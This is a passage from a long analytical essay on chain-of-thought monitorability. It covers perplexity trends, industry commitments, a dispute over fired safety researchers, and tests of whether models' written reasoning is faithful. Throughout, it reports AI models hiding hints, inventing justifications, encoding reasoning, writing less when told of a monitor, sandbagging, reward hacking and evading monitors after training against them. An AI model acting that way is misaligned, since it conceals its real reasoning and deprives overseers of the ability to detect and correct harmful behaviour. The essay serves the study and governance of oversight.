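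High mutual information doesn't guarantee readable text, however. If "zil mur" always led to the same answer, it would be highly informative, but only to someone who knew the code. The improved monitoring results suggest that no such code developed in the tests, but a stronger model under more pressure might behave differently. The method also adds a training stage, and it isn't known how much that would cost for a frontier model or how much it would reduce performance.

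### When a better model needs less text

All these estimates assume that a developer can keep improving a model while its need to write out its reasoning stays roughly the same, but recent evidence suggests otherwise. OpenAI's November study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that a base model reasons better without a written chain of thought as it gets better at predicting text. Some architecture changes also improve this unwritten reasoning.

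Perplexity, the usual measure of prediction, is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the tokens that come next. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives its logarithm as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the figure for recent models is below 2.3. Pachocki treats perplexity as the main sign of general progress, and attributes new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity to such progress.

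The same progress therefore makes written reasoning less necessary. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. The correlation alone doesn't show that better prediction is the cause, because developers also changed other things between models. But it is consistent with Pachocki's remark, after the reports about Astra, that monitorability was "trending in a negative direction, for reasons not contingent on architecture changes".

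OpenAI's recent models suggest that keeping reasoning readable may, for a while, have meant giving up unusually little capability. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the company's perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Most of the progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models, which made written reasoning more useful. Perplexity has improved again since GPT-5.3. The timing is uncertain, because OpenAI acknowledges that it used little test data, and thezvi reports a concern that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of measurement.

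A developer could still make a better model write out its steps, even if the model no longer needed to. Suppose today's model needs 1,000 tokens of reasoning to solve 70% of a set of problems, and its successor solves 70% without any. Making the successor write those tokens would add computation and delay without improving accuracy, so the only benefit would be for monitoring. The text would also be weaker evidence of how the model reached its answers, because it could have reached the same ones without it.

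To keep written reasoning necessary, the developer would have to hold back the model's general improvement. TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* reports that Pachocki said at Astra's launch that OpenAI would withhold scaling if its ability to monitor alignment fell too far. This could be a far greater sacrifice than the 7% to 22% of additional training computation that might replace a looped design, because it would include whatever the next model could have done in mathematics, medicine or programming. No developer has published an estimate of how much capability it would give up by keeping its models' no-CoT time horizon below a fixed limit, such as ten minutes.

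## What has been proposed, promised and required since 2025

Holding back a model because its reasoning has become too hard to read would go well beyond what researchers asked for in 2025. The position paper that began the policy debate left such decisions to developers.

### What the position paper asked for

Korbak and colleagues asked developers of frontier models to agree on standard tests of monitorability, run them periodically, and publish the results, methods and limitations in their system cards, unless the tests prove to have no safety value. They also asked developers to consider a model's monitorability when deciding whether to train or deploy it, along with how well their monitors work and how inclined the model is to misbehave.

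The paper's recommendations don't prohibit anything, so a company could follow all of them and still release a model whose reasoning nobody can read. In the paper's examples, a developer considering a design without a monitorable chain of thought might go ahead and record its reasons in the system card. If a model becomes harder to monitor during training, the developer might go back to an earlier saved version. The developer might also accept a model that is slightly harder to monitor if grading its reasoning made it behave much better.

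Korbak and colleagues showed this restraint because they worried that a firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought in its current form could rule out better safety methods. They also didn't know how much monitorability is enough. For example, a monitor that raises many false alarms can still be useful if the model can easily try again.

The paper also states that it represents its authors' own views. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but the paper did not commit those companies to anything.

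Researchers and companies have since discussed stricter rules. The table applies four of them, from the mildest to the strictest, to GPT-6 Astra.

| Rule | What it would have required for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|
| Report monitorability | Publish the test results, including the fall from GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Do not train on the reasoning text | Keep the chain of thought out of everything that training rewards or penalises |
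| Justify designs that reduce readability | Disclose any change that lets the model compute more before each token, and explain why it was worth making |
| Stop below a threshold | Set a minimum score in advance, and withhold the model if it scored lower |

### Reporting

OpenAI has done much of what the paper asked on reporting. It published its tests and most of the data behind them, and in March 2026 it began including chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability in its system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The Decoder reports that this model controlled its reasoning in 0.3% of cases when the chain of thought was 10,000 characters long. OpenAI presented this limitation as reassuring in its announcement, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

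Six months later, OpenAI also published bad news. According to Understanding AI, Astra's system card reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI released the model anyway, which the position paper allows. The report gave outsiders grounds to object but did not oblige the company to change its plans.

In December 2026 draganover called on all frontier developers to publish how the perplexity of their base models relates to their no-CoT time horizons, as OpenAI has done. Outsiders could then use a base model's perplexity to estimate how much the finished model might do without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic has also published perplexity scores.

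Companies that signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time a model reaches the market, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The report covers evaluations, safety measures and the findings of external evaluators. It must also contain five randomly selected samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation, so that someone outside the company can assess the work. OpenAI has signed the whole code.

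TNW presents this as the paper's recommendation turned into a formal filing, but the duties it describes apply to evaluations in general. If "outputs" means final answers, a sample from the Mozart test would contain only the question and "128", even if the model had written out its steps. TNW cites no provision that requires the reasoning to be readable. As TNW describes the duties, a developer that has to report a poor monitorability score does not have to improve it.

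### Keeping training away from the reasoning

A stricter rule would bar developers from scoring the chain of thought during training, because a model penalised for what it writes may learn to leave out its real reasons. Korbak and colleagues warned of this risk but did not recommend a ban.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI has "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process" since its first reasoning model, o1-preview.

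Pachocki gives the same rule as the main reason OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users. If customers could read the reasoning, the company would face pressure to clean up anything embarrassing, and training would be the obvious way to do it. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on the text. Hiding the text serves both purposes, so outsiders can't tell from the practice which mattered more.

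Korbak and colleagues saw the same risk in showing users the reasoning, but also a benefit, since users could report problems. They made no recommendation either way. Hiding the reasoning from users to keep it honest can leave the developer as the only party able to read it.

The rule can be hard to follow when a model's reasoning also serves as a message. Suppose a programming agent writes a note telling a second agent what it plans to do next. The note is part of how the agents reason together, but the developer may need to train the model not to send misleading messages. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning is increasingly mixed with communication and tool use that OpenAI has to supervise, which blurs the boundary it wants to keep between reasoning and what it supervises.

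Training can also shape the reasoning when no grader sees it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look harmless may make the reasoning look harmless too. Developers also fix flaws in training tasks when a chain of thought reveals that a model is exploiting them, but flaws that models exploit without mentioning them remain in the next training run, and models keep earning rewards from them. Over many runs, this could favour models that write less about what they are doing.

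Not every developer follows such a rule. DeepSeek, for example, used a language reward when training R1. OpenAI has said it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, but that doesn't rule out small or indirect pressure.

### The dispute over designs

Korbak and colleagues had asked developers only to think about designs that reduce monitorability and to document their decisions. By the summer of 2026, some researchers wanted companies to agree not to use such designs. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says that Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for such an agreement. Mikita Balesni, who had joined OpenAI after co-writing the position paper, posted a link to it in an internal channel that included Pachocki.

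By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that prevent people from seeing a model's reasoning. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. In a post quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, he called a proposal of this kind one of the most important things the industry could do to lower the risk from AI, though not enough on its own.

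On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Greenblatt wrote on X that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head", which he found extremely concerning. Pachocki replied by warning of a race toward models that can't be monitored and comparing the depth of OpenAI's models with GPT-4's. Such a race is plausible even if the reports were wrong, because a company that believes its rival gained from less readable reasoning has a reason to do the same.

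*An Alien Mind* followed on 6 September. In it, Pachocki conceded much of the critics' case, writing that OpenAI's ability to rely on CoT monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He blamed the blurred boundary around supervision, models' growing control over their own reasoning, and their growing ability to work without writing it out. He did not list architecture among the causes. He hoped to recover some of the lost ability by training monitors that also have access to the model's internal states. The two men therefore agreed that models were doing more without written reasoning, but how much OpenAI's choice of design had contributed remained an open question.

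Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. All three had co-written the position paper, Korbak and Balesni as joint first authors. According to Hindustan Times, the company suspected them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher. Balesni says investigators identified that researcher as Greenblatt.

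OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach went beyond what the three had described in public. They denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. They gave no details, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private.

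The researchers say they received no written explanation. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the organisation investigating how the company's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. In a post quoted by Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says OpenAI told him it had fired him because of how he communicated with METR. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says it told her she was fired for accessing an executive's email. She had opened a message by mistake, through access that OpenAI had given her for recruiting and had failed to remove when she asked. A company spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

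Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI also cited their use of disappearing messages on Signal as a reason for firing them. The company says it had not approved the app, but that this was not the only reason. Korbak calls such messages basic security practice. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. Korbak believes the company dismissed him for his warnings about monitorability. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni as saying they were "fired for prioritizing safety" over OpenAI's near-term interests. OpenAI has not published the evidence from its investigation, so outsiders can't determine which account is right.

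On 8 October the three published a letter with a stricter demand than any in the 2025 paper. They wrote that companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability as long as they rely on it for safety. OpenAI's research leaders agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". This was not a promise to stop such developments, because a company can support a joint commitment and continue as before until one exists.

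Secrecy makes any rule about designs hard to enforce. Anthropic has agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but its employees may not share model architectures with them, because it considers the risk of a leak too high. Assessors under such terms could test how well a model reasons without writing, but might not learn how often it loops through its layers. A company could instead publish its model's opaque serial depth, which reveals much less about the design. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 was a rough statement of this kind, though the public cannot check it.

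### A limit without a number

The strictest rule would require a developer to stop when it can no longer monitor its models well enough. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wants companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become "widely mandated safety bars", which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. He also repeats OpenAI's promise to withhold scaling if necessary, but gives no score at which the company would have to do so.

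Without a fixed minimum score, a developer can nearly always find reasons to accept the latest decline. Suppose a monitor's score falls from 0.72 to 0.58 because the new model more often writes no reasoning at all. The developer could release the model and truthfully say that the reasoning the model does write is as informative as ever. A minimum of 0.60, set beforehand, would require the developer to hold the model back.

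OpenAI's safety cases could become a stopping rule. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In its November study, OpenAI calls monitorability "a core pillar" of its safety cases and expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as it scales them up. If a safety case depends on a monitor catching bad behaviour, and tests show that the monitor often misses it, the company should have to find other evidence or wait.

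*Managing frontier AI risk* describes two safety reviews where this could happen. OpenAI requires one before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company says it has paused training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its standards. It doesn't attribute these decisions to a minimum level of monitorability, so they don't show that a poor monitorability score would stop a release.

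Other evidence might be hard to find. The forum post *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that OpenAI has no promising backup plan, and that within a year CoT monitoring will very probably be unable to do what the company now relies on it to do. Pachocki is more hopeful about new kinds of monitor, but also expects progress in AI to depend increasingly on confidence in monitoring.

On 22 November, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limiting capability instead. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specified milestone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) quotes his example of a milestone, "the development of a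 successor to CoT monitors".

On OpenAI's main test data, a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems, and the company expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. If the industry set its first limit at 0.70, for example, a developer at 0.76 could keep improving its base models until they reached 0.70, and would then have to wait for the milestone. The proposal would not require the developer to keep its models' reasoning readable in the meantime.

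Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses in the measure. Developers use different training and test data, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so another company couldn't tell whether it had reached 0.70 unless everyone used the same test text. Written reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity, so such a limit would leave developers free to improve their models through longer or better chains of thought. This might encourage them to rely on written reasoning.

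A limit on computing power would be easier to define, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount. A METR employee quoted by thezvi prefers perplexity for this reason, but is not sure it is the right measure.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the proposal. According to The Vanguard USA, neither Pachocki's post nor TechCrunch's report on it mentions another developer agreeing. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that Pachocki did not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

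### Agreements since September

The main joint agreement since the dispute began deals with safety controls more broadly. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe as a set of voluntary commitments. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies and the US government set dates for carrying it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the following:

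- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. It is also to announce a process for introducing controls that monitor the alignment of its models, so that they don't access digital systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for these controls, and aims to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

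CNA's account of the meeting doesn't mention readable reasoning. A company could use CoT monitoring to meet the commitment on controls, but it could also try to do so by monitoring only its models' actions.

A narrower agreement deals with reasoning directly. On 16 November OpenAI signed contracts with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months. One claim they will examine is that if a model were working against its developer, its reasoning for doing so would be detectable. They will have access to unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and will run their own tests.

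Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removals affect what readers can judge. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors, but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

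## Do the findings justify a requirement of readable reasoning?

The argument for keeping reasoning readable has three premises about how AI systems and their developers work and one about what developers owe other people.

1. To prevent serious harm, overseers need evidence of what a model intends, as well as a record of what it does. (Empirical)
2. A model's written reasoning supplies some evidence of intent that its actions don't. (Empirical)
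3. Developers can preserve or destroy this evidence through their choices about design and training. (Empirical)
4. Developers ought to preserve evidence that helps prevent serious harm, unless the cost is too high or something else would serve as well. (Value judgement)

If all four hold, developers ought to keep their models' reasoning readable, subject to the two exceptions in the last premise.

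The first premise is most convincing for sandbagging, which is hard to detect from actions alone. It is less convincing for destructive actions, which a monitor can often recognise without knowing the motive. Korbak and colleagues support the second premise with examples of models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" when they misbehaved. They also note that reasoning can reveal a model's goals even if the model takes no harmful action. The text can mislead a monitor, as it may have done when AISI's monitor missed more violations with the reasoning than without it, but the second premise is only that the text sometimes helps.

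The third premise is only partly true. A developer can avoid a particular design or choose not to grade the text, but OpenAI's November study suggests that getting better at prediction also reduces how much models need to write. Preserving the evidence might then mean holding back general progress, so a great deal depends on how much lost progress would be too much.

Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion, for instance because they think faster medical research is worth some loss of oversight. The conclusion also concerns only what developers ought to do. To justify a requirement, its defenders also have to show that developers would do too little without one, and that someone outside the company could check whether they comply.

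### The text is unfaithful anyway

If a model's text doesn't reflect what decided its answer, preserving the text may achieve very little. The main evidence for this objection comes from hint tests. A researcher asks a question, asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer, and keeps the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer. The researcher then checks whether the chain of thought (CoT) mentions the hint.

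Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published such tests in April 2025. According to Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of mentioning the hints.

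Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, found the same pattern in three small open models, which omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. But they argue that a CoT can be incomplete without being false, because it compresses a large internal computation into a few sentences and has to leave things out.

To test whether these texts contributed to the answers, the researchers replaced each text with three dots and had the model answer again. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting with a larger model 72% did. Even in that setting, more than a quarter of the texts made no difference to the answer.

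They then separated a hint's direct influence on an answer from its influence through the reasoning that the model writes after seeing the hint. In an example with invented figures, the hint is a professor's opinion that the answer is C.

| Question includes the hint | Reasoning given to the model | Probability of answering C |
|---|---|---|
| No | Written without the hint | 10% |
| Yes | Written without the hint | 30% |
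| No | Written after seeing the hint | 35% |

The direct effect is the difference between the first two rows, or 20 percentage points. The indirect effect is the difference between the first and third rows, or 25 points. In the third row, the professor's opinion is left out of the model's input, but text written under the influence of that opinion still makes the model more likely to choose C.

With the professor's hint, Zaman and Srivastava found a significant indirect effect for every small model on every set of questions, even though the texts never mentioned the hint. The direct effect was generally larger when a line of metadata stated the answer, while the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was subtler, with black squares marking the correct answers in the worked examples. But with the metadata hint, one reasoning model, Qwen 3 32B, wrote text that made the hinted answer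 less likely.

These results show that the text can affect the answer, but a reader might still be unable to find the hint's influence in it. If the professor's opinion leads a model to write three plausible steps towards C, those steps help produce the answer without revealing the professor's part in it. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out in 1963 that a person can have a reason for an action, and perform it, but not for that reason. A doctor deciding whether to accept a model's recommendation may need only a sound justification, but an overseer looking for a bad motive needs to know the reason the model actually acted on.

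Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether more attempts would bring the hint out. They collected 128 answers to each question. If n of the answers followed the hint and c of those mentioned it, the chance that a random set of k contains at least one mention is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With the professor's hint, this reached almost 90% for Google's Gemma 3 4B at k = 16, but stayed below 50% for the other two small models. For those three models, more attempts hardly helped with the other kinds of hint.

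Finding a mention of the hint somewhere in a set of answers is weak support for relying on the written reasoning. Suppose 40 answers followed the hint and four of them mentioned it. A set of 16 drawn from those 40 will contain at least one mention 88% of the time, but a monitor that judges a single answer will find one only 10% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the flat results for the other hints count against the idea that models are occasionally faithful at random. But a model that mentioned a hint at random once in a thousand answers would also produce nearly flat results as the set grew.

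Their automated judge was also poor. It agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The main findings held when they kept only texts that contained no words from the hint.

METR's test in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) comes closer to a monitor's actual job. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B maths problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to each answer. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer, while others took work, such as an email containing a brainteaser that the model had to solve before adding 4 to the result.

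METR examined 21,272 runs in which models needed written reasoning to use the clue, and found only three in which the model might have neither shown its steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is lenient. If the clue says that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2, a model passes even if it gives a false source for the expression, because a reader can follow the arithmetic. When METR counted models as faithful only if they mentioned the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on difficult clues.

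A monitor that saw the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the runs in which a model used the clue. It correctly cleared 96.2% of the other runs. The detection rate was still 99% for clues that the models could understand without writing anything. Brief or dishonest reasoning can therefore reveal that a model used a clue, since a correct answer to a very hard problem is suspicious if no derivation supports it.

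A harmful motive may not leave such an obvious gap. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, and that prompt may have led them to mention the clues more often. A monitor with these rates would be hard to use where misbehaviour is rare. If 100 out of 100,000 runs used a clue, it would catch about 99 of them and raise about 3,800 false alarms.

The three kinds of hint that METR copied from Anthropic's tests were all trivial, in that models could use them to get the answer without any written reasoning. The low rates at which models mention hints in such tests are therefore weak evidence about tasks that require written reasoning. But this argument weakens as models improve, because a clue that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to work through in writing might be trivial for GPT-6 Astra.

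The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that the text explains a model's decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez et al., 2025) found that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems treated the CoT as a way to interpret the model. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts too. The rates were fairly low, but an agent that works for a long time has many chances to produce an unfaithful response. If each response independently had a 1% chance of being unfaithful, a session of 100 responses would have a 63% chance of containing at least one.

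None of this refutes the second premise, which requires only that the text be evidence, not a complete explanation. A monitor can learn from an incomplete record as long as it doesn't treat the absence of suspicious text as proof that the model did nothing wrong.

### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people were wrong about what had influenced them. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that position had affected their choice. People also do a lot of thinking that they never put into words. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* similarly questions the assumption that language models' answers should depend only on the written steps.

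A requirement of readable reasoning would impose a duty on the developer rather than test the model's merit. This answers the objection that it is unfair to demand from a machine an account of its reasoning that no person could give. Societies already impose similar duties on people without assuming that they understand their own reasoning. Doctors keep notes, judges give written reasons, and airliners record what the pilots say in the cockpit. The case for keeping records is stronger for a model, because its developer can run thousands of copies at once and nobody can rely on shared human psychology to guess its motives.

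The comparison is also weakened by a difference in timing. Nisbett and Wilson studied explanations that people gave afterwards, whereas a reasoning model writes its CoT before it answers and can use what it has written. METR treats the CoT as a scratchpad for memory and planning, rather than as a story about the model's reasoning. A closer parallel to the shoppers is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which added 36 and 59 one way and then explained its answer using the method taught in schools. The human evidence is therefore a good reason to distrust a model's later explanations, but a weaker reason to distrust working notes that the model needed.

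The objection is stronger against making readable reasoning a condition for trusting a model's conclusions. Human experts can't list everything that influenced their conclusions either, so users who rejected conclusions for that reason would have to reject the experts' work too. Users can often check the stated argument instead, as they would a mathematical proof, and then it matters little how the author came up with it.

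### Readable text that explains nothing

A rule requiring readable reasoning might make the text clear without making it accurate. The false arguments in Chen and colleagues' second experiment were readable, and a developer who trained for readability could encourage more of them. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, published in October 2025, predicts that the result would depend on what the training penalises. The model might invent other words for topics it is penalised for mentioning. If it is penalised for anything suspicious or incomprehensible, it might disguise its reasoning as ordinary text, which is much worse for monitoring.

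Training can create the same pressure without grading the CoT, so a ban on grading it would not be enough to prevent it. The roadmap cites work in which penalising a model for mentioning "cheating" in its answers also made it mention cheating less in its reasoning, while it continued to cheat.

The best reply is to judge readability by what a monitor can learn from the text, and to keep the tests separate from the training. An assessor can plant an influence that the developer did not train for and see whether a monitor detects it. If developers trained models to mention planted hints, the hint test would stop measuring anything useful. Zaman and Srivastava make a similar point about training models to admit that they exploited a flaw in a task. The test cases for that method closely resembled the training cases, so it isn't clear that the models would be as open about anything else.

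Developers might also make reasoning more useful to an ordinary reader without grading it. The roadmap describes one proposal in which the model in training starts to write a plan, and at a random point a frozen copy takes over and has to finish the task. Because the frozen copy can't learn a new code, the training rewards only text that another model can already use.

Nobody had built this system when the roadmap appeared, and few of the other proposals had been tested experimentally. One that had been tested was having a second model rewrite the reasoning. In a 2024 experiment, two models trained hard enough against such a rewriter still passed hidden messages through it. The objection therefore remains serious. A rule based on tests is better than one based on appearance, but a developer can study the tests too, and over several years its models may become good at passing them.

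### Internal readouts could do the job better

A model's internal states exist whether or not it writes anything, so a monitor that could read them reliably would be more useful than one that depends on text. Brauer and colleagues recovered hidden numbers and names from internal states, but nobody has yet recovered a long plan. Outsiders still depend on the developer for access to a closed model's states.

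Anyone writing a requirement today shouldn't assume this will always be so. Korbak and colleagues worry that firm commitments could block better methods, so the requirement could be that overseers can find out what a model is reasoning about, by whatever method the developer chooses. The developer would then have to show, on the same tests, that a new method catches at least as much as reading the text did before giving up readable text.

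The roadmap considers one such method: letting a model reason in whatever form works best and having a separate model translate the result for monitors. COCONUT's ability to switch between internal reasoning and ordinary text is some evidence that this is possible. The developer would run the translator only when the stakes justified it, so most uses wouldn't require long written reasoning. If the translator also stayed out of the main training process, there would be less training pressure on it to hide anything.

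If the original reasoning is unreadable, it will be hard to tell whether a translator is producing an accurate account or just a plausible story. A developer could start by testing the translator on tasks such as the systems of equations, where researchers know the intermediate values, but success there wouldn't show that the translator could report an intention to deceive.

Even a good monitor of a model's internal states might work best alongside one that reads its written reasoning. If two monitors each miss 20% of violations and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only 4%, but the second adds nothing if both always miss the same cases. Text and internal states are different enough that the two monitors may miss different violations, which is a reason to keep both for as long as both work.

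### A developer that complies alone loses ground

Suppose two competing developers can each gain an advantage over the other by adopting a design whose reasoning nobody can read. Each is better off adopting it whatever the other does, so both adopt it. They end up level again, but now nobody can monitor either developer's models through their reasoning.

This is an objection to asking one company to act alone. It also supports a rule that covers all of them, because such a rule would leave their relative positions unchanged. According to the roadmap, readable models could remain standard even if other designs could perform better, provided that developers or governments keep those alternatives from being built or released. But the rule would have to cover every company or country that could build a competitive model, and someone would have to verify designs that companies treat as trade secrets.

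Some duties are also easier than others for a company to meet when its competitors don't. Reporting test results takes little effort, and giving up looped layers might require a modest amount of extra training, but a company that holds a model back until monitoring catches up could lose its place in the market.

Readable reasoning also benefits the company by making its models easier to debug. Korbak and colleagues note that researchers have used it to discover that a model was failing a test because of a software bug, or passing because it had memorised the answers. But the company's benefit doesn't include the harm that better monitoring would prevent for other people, so it will probably preserve less readability than the public would want. That is the strongest reason to require readable reasoning instead of leaving the choice to each company.

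### Silence, codes and false explanations

Unwritten reasoning is not dishonest in itself. On the traditional definition, lying is stating something you believe is false in order to make someone else believe it. A model that answers the Mozart question with "128", with or without a row of dots, has not lied by this definition, because it has stated only the correct answer.

But the philosopher Thomas Carson argues in *Lying and Deception* (2010) that withholding information can be deception when there is a clear expectation or obligation to provide it. Nobody expects rough notes to mention everything that influenced their author, so if METR is right to see the CoT as a scratchpad, leaving out a hint isn't deceptive. A rule directing the public to rely on the text as a record of the model's reasons would change what readers expect, and the same omission could then mislead them.

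It also matters whether a model leaves out a step because it doesn't need to write it or because someone is watching. Researchers can distinguish these causes by running the same task with and without a message about a monitor. In OpenAI's decoy-system test, Astra wrote much less once it had information about the monitor. It wrote nothing false, but leaving out reasoning because of a monitor is closer to concealment than leaving out steps because the model can answer without them.

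Encoded text doesn't have to be deceptive either. Someone who reads "zil mur" knows that they don't understand it. The gardening sentences are misleading, even though "Roses need sun" is true. Neither sentence is a lie on the traditional definition, but together they give the reader a false idea of what the model is working on. An invented justification also misleads, because the reason it presents as decisive played no part in the answer.

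Calling any of this dishonest assumes that the model intends to mislead, and people disagree about whether models have intentions of that kind. Training might reward the gardening sentences even if nothing in the model represented a reader. The text would then mislead a monitor as a moth's bark-coloured wings mislead a bird. Accusing the model of lying would be a mistake, but the monitor would be just as wrong about what the model was doing as if the model had lied.

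For a rule about developers, the effect of the reasoning on its reader therefore matters more than the model's state of mind. An overseer who sees an empty CoT or a string of unknown words can tell that something is missing, and can examine the model's actions or refuse to approve them. A convincing false explanation gives the overseer no reason to look further. A sensible rule would treat disguised or invented reasoning as more serious than missing reasoning, and would not encourage developers to fill every gap with text.

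### A blanket rule or a limited one

A blanket rule would require a model to reason readably on every task. A limited rule would require this only when a mistake or a hostile act could do great harm and the task is too long for the model to complete without writing out its reasoning.

| Task | Blanket rule | Limited rule | Value of the text to an overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering the Mozart question in a quiz | Applies | Doesn't apply | Low, since the model may not need the steps it writes |
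| Solving a long puzzle in a game | Applies | Doesn't apply | The model may depend on the text, but little is at stake |
| Spending hours on a company's security software | Applies | Applies | High, if the model can't do the harmful parts without writing |
| Approving one large, irreversible payment | Applies | Doesn't apply | Uncertain, since the decision may need very little reasoning |

The blanket rule is simpler to state and avoids disputes over which tasks count as dangerous. But it would require the most extra text when models can answer without it, which is when the text is least informative.

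The limited rule places most of its burden where the text is most likely to contain the reasoning. It fits the two-part safety case in the October 2025 roadmap. The developer first shows that the model can't cause a catastrophe without its CoT, and then that a monitor would catch any reasoning in the CoT that could lead to one. If both are true, the CoT doesn't have to be a complete or faithful record. The model may write irrelevant remarks and do harmless work internally, as long as it can't do dangerous work without a monitor noticing.

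Showing the first part is difficult. A developer may overestimate what the model can do without a CoT, because the model can use the text of its answer as a scratchpad. The developer may also underestimate this ability, because the tests don't include filler tokens or because the model fails on purpose.

The no-CoT time horizon is also the wrong measure for this purpose, because it marks a 50% success rate, and a model that can try a dangerous task many times may need to succeed only once. If a model with a ten-minute horizon still solves 20% of fifty-minute problems, a logistic curve gives it a 1% success rate on problems that take a person about 35 hours. Such a long extrapolation is unreliable, but a ten-minute horizon still wouldn't show that the model is safe on tasks that take a day.

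For the second part, the developer has to try to make the model evade the monitor. The roadmap recommends the approach of Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, who gave models more and more help. They explained how the monitoring worked, suggested ways to hide the reasoning, gave the models private space to plan, and ran an automated search for better strategies. With enough reinforcement learning against the monitor, the models evaded it completely.

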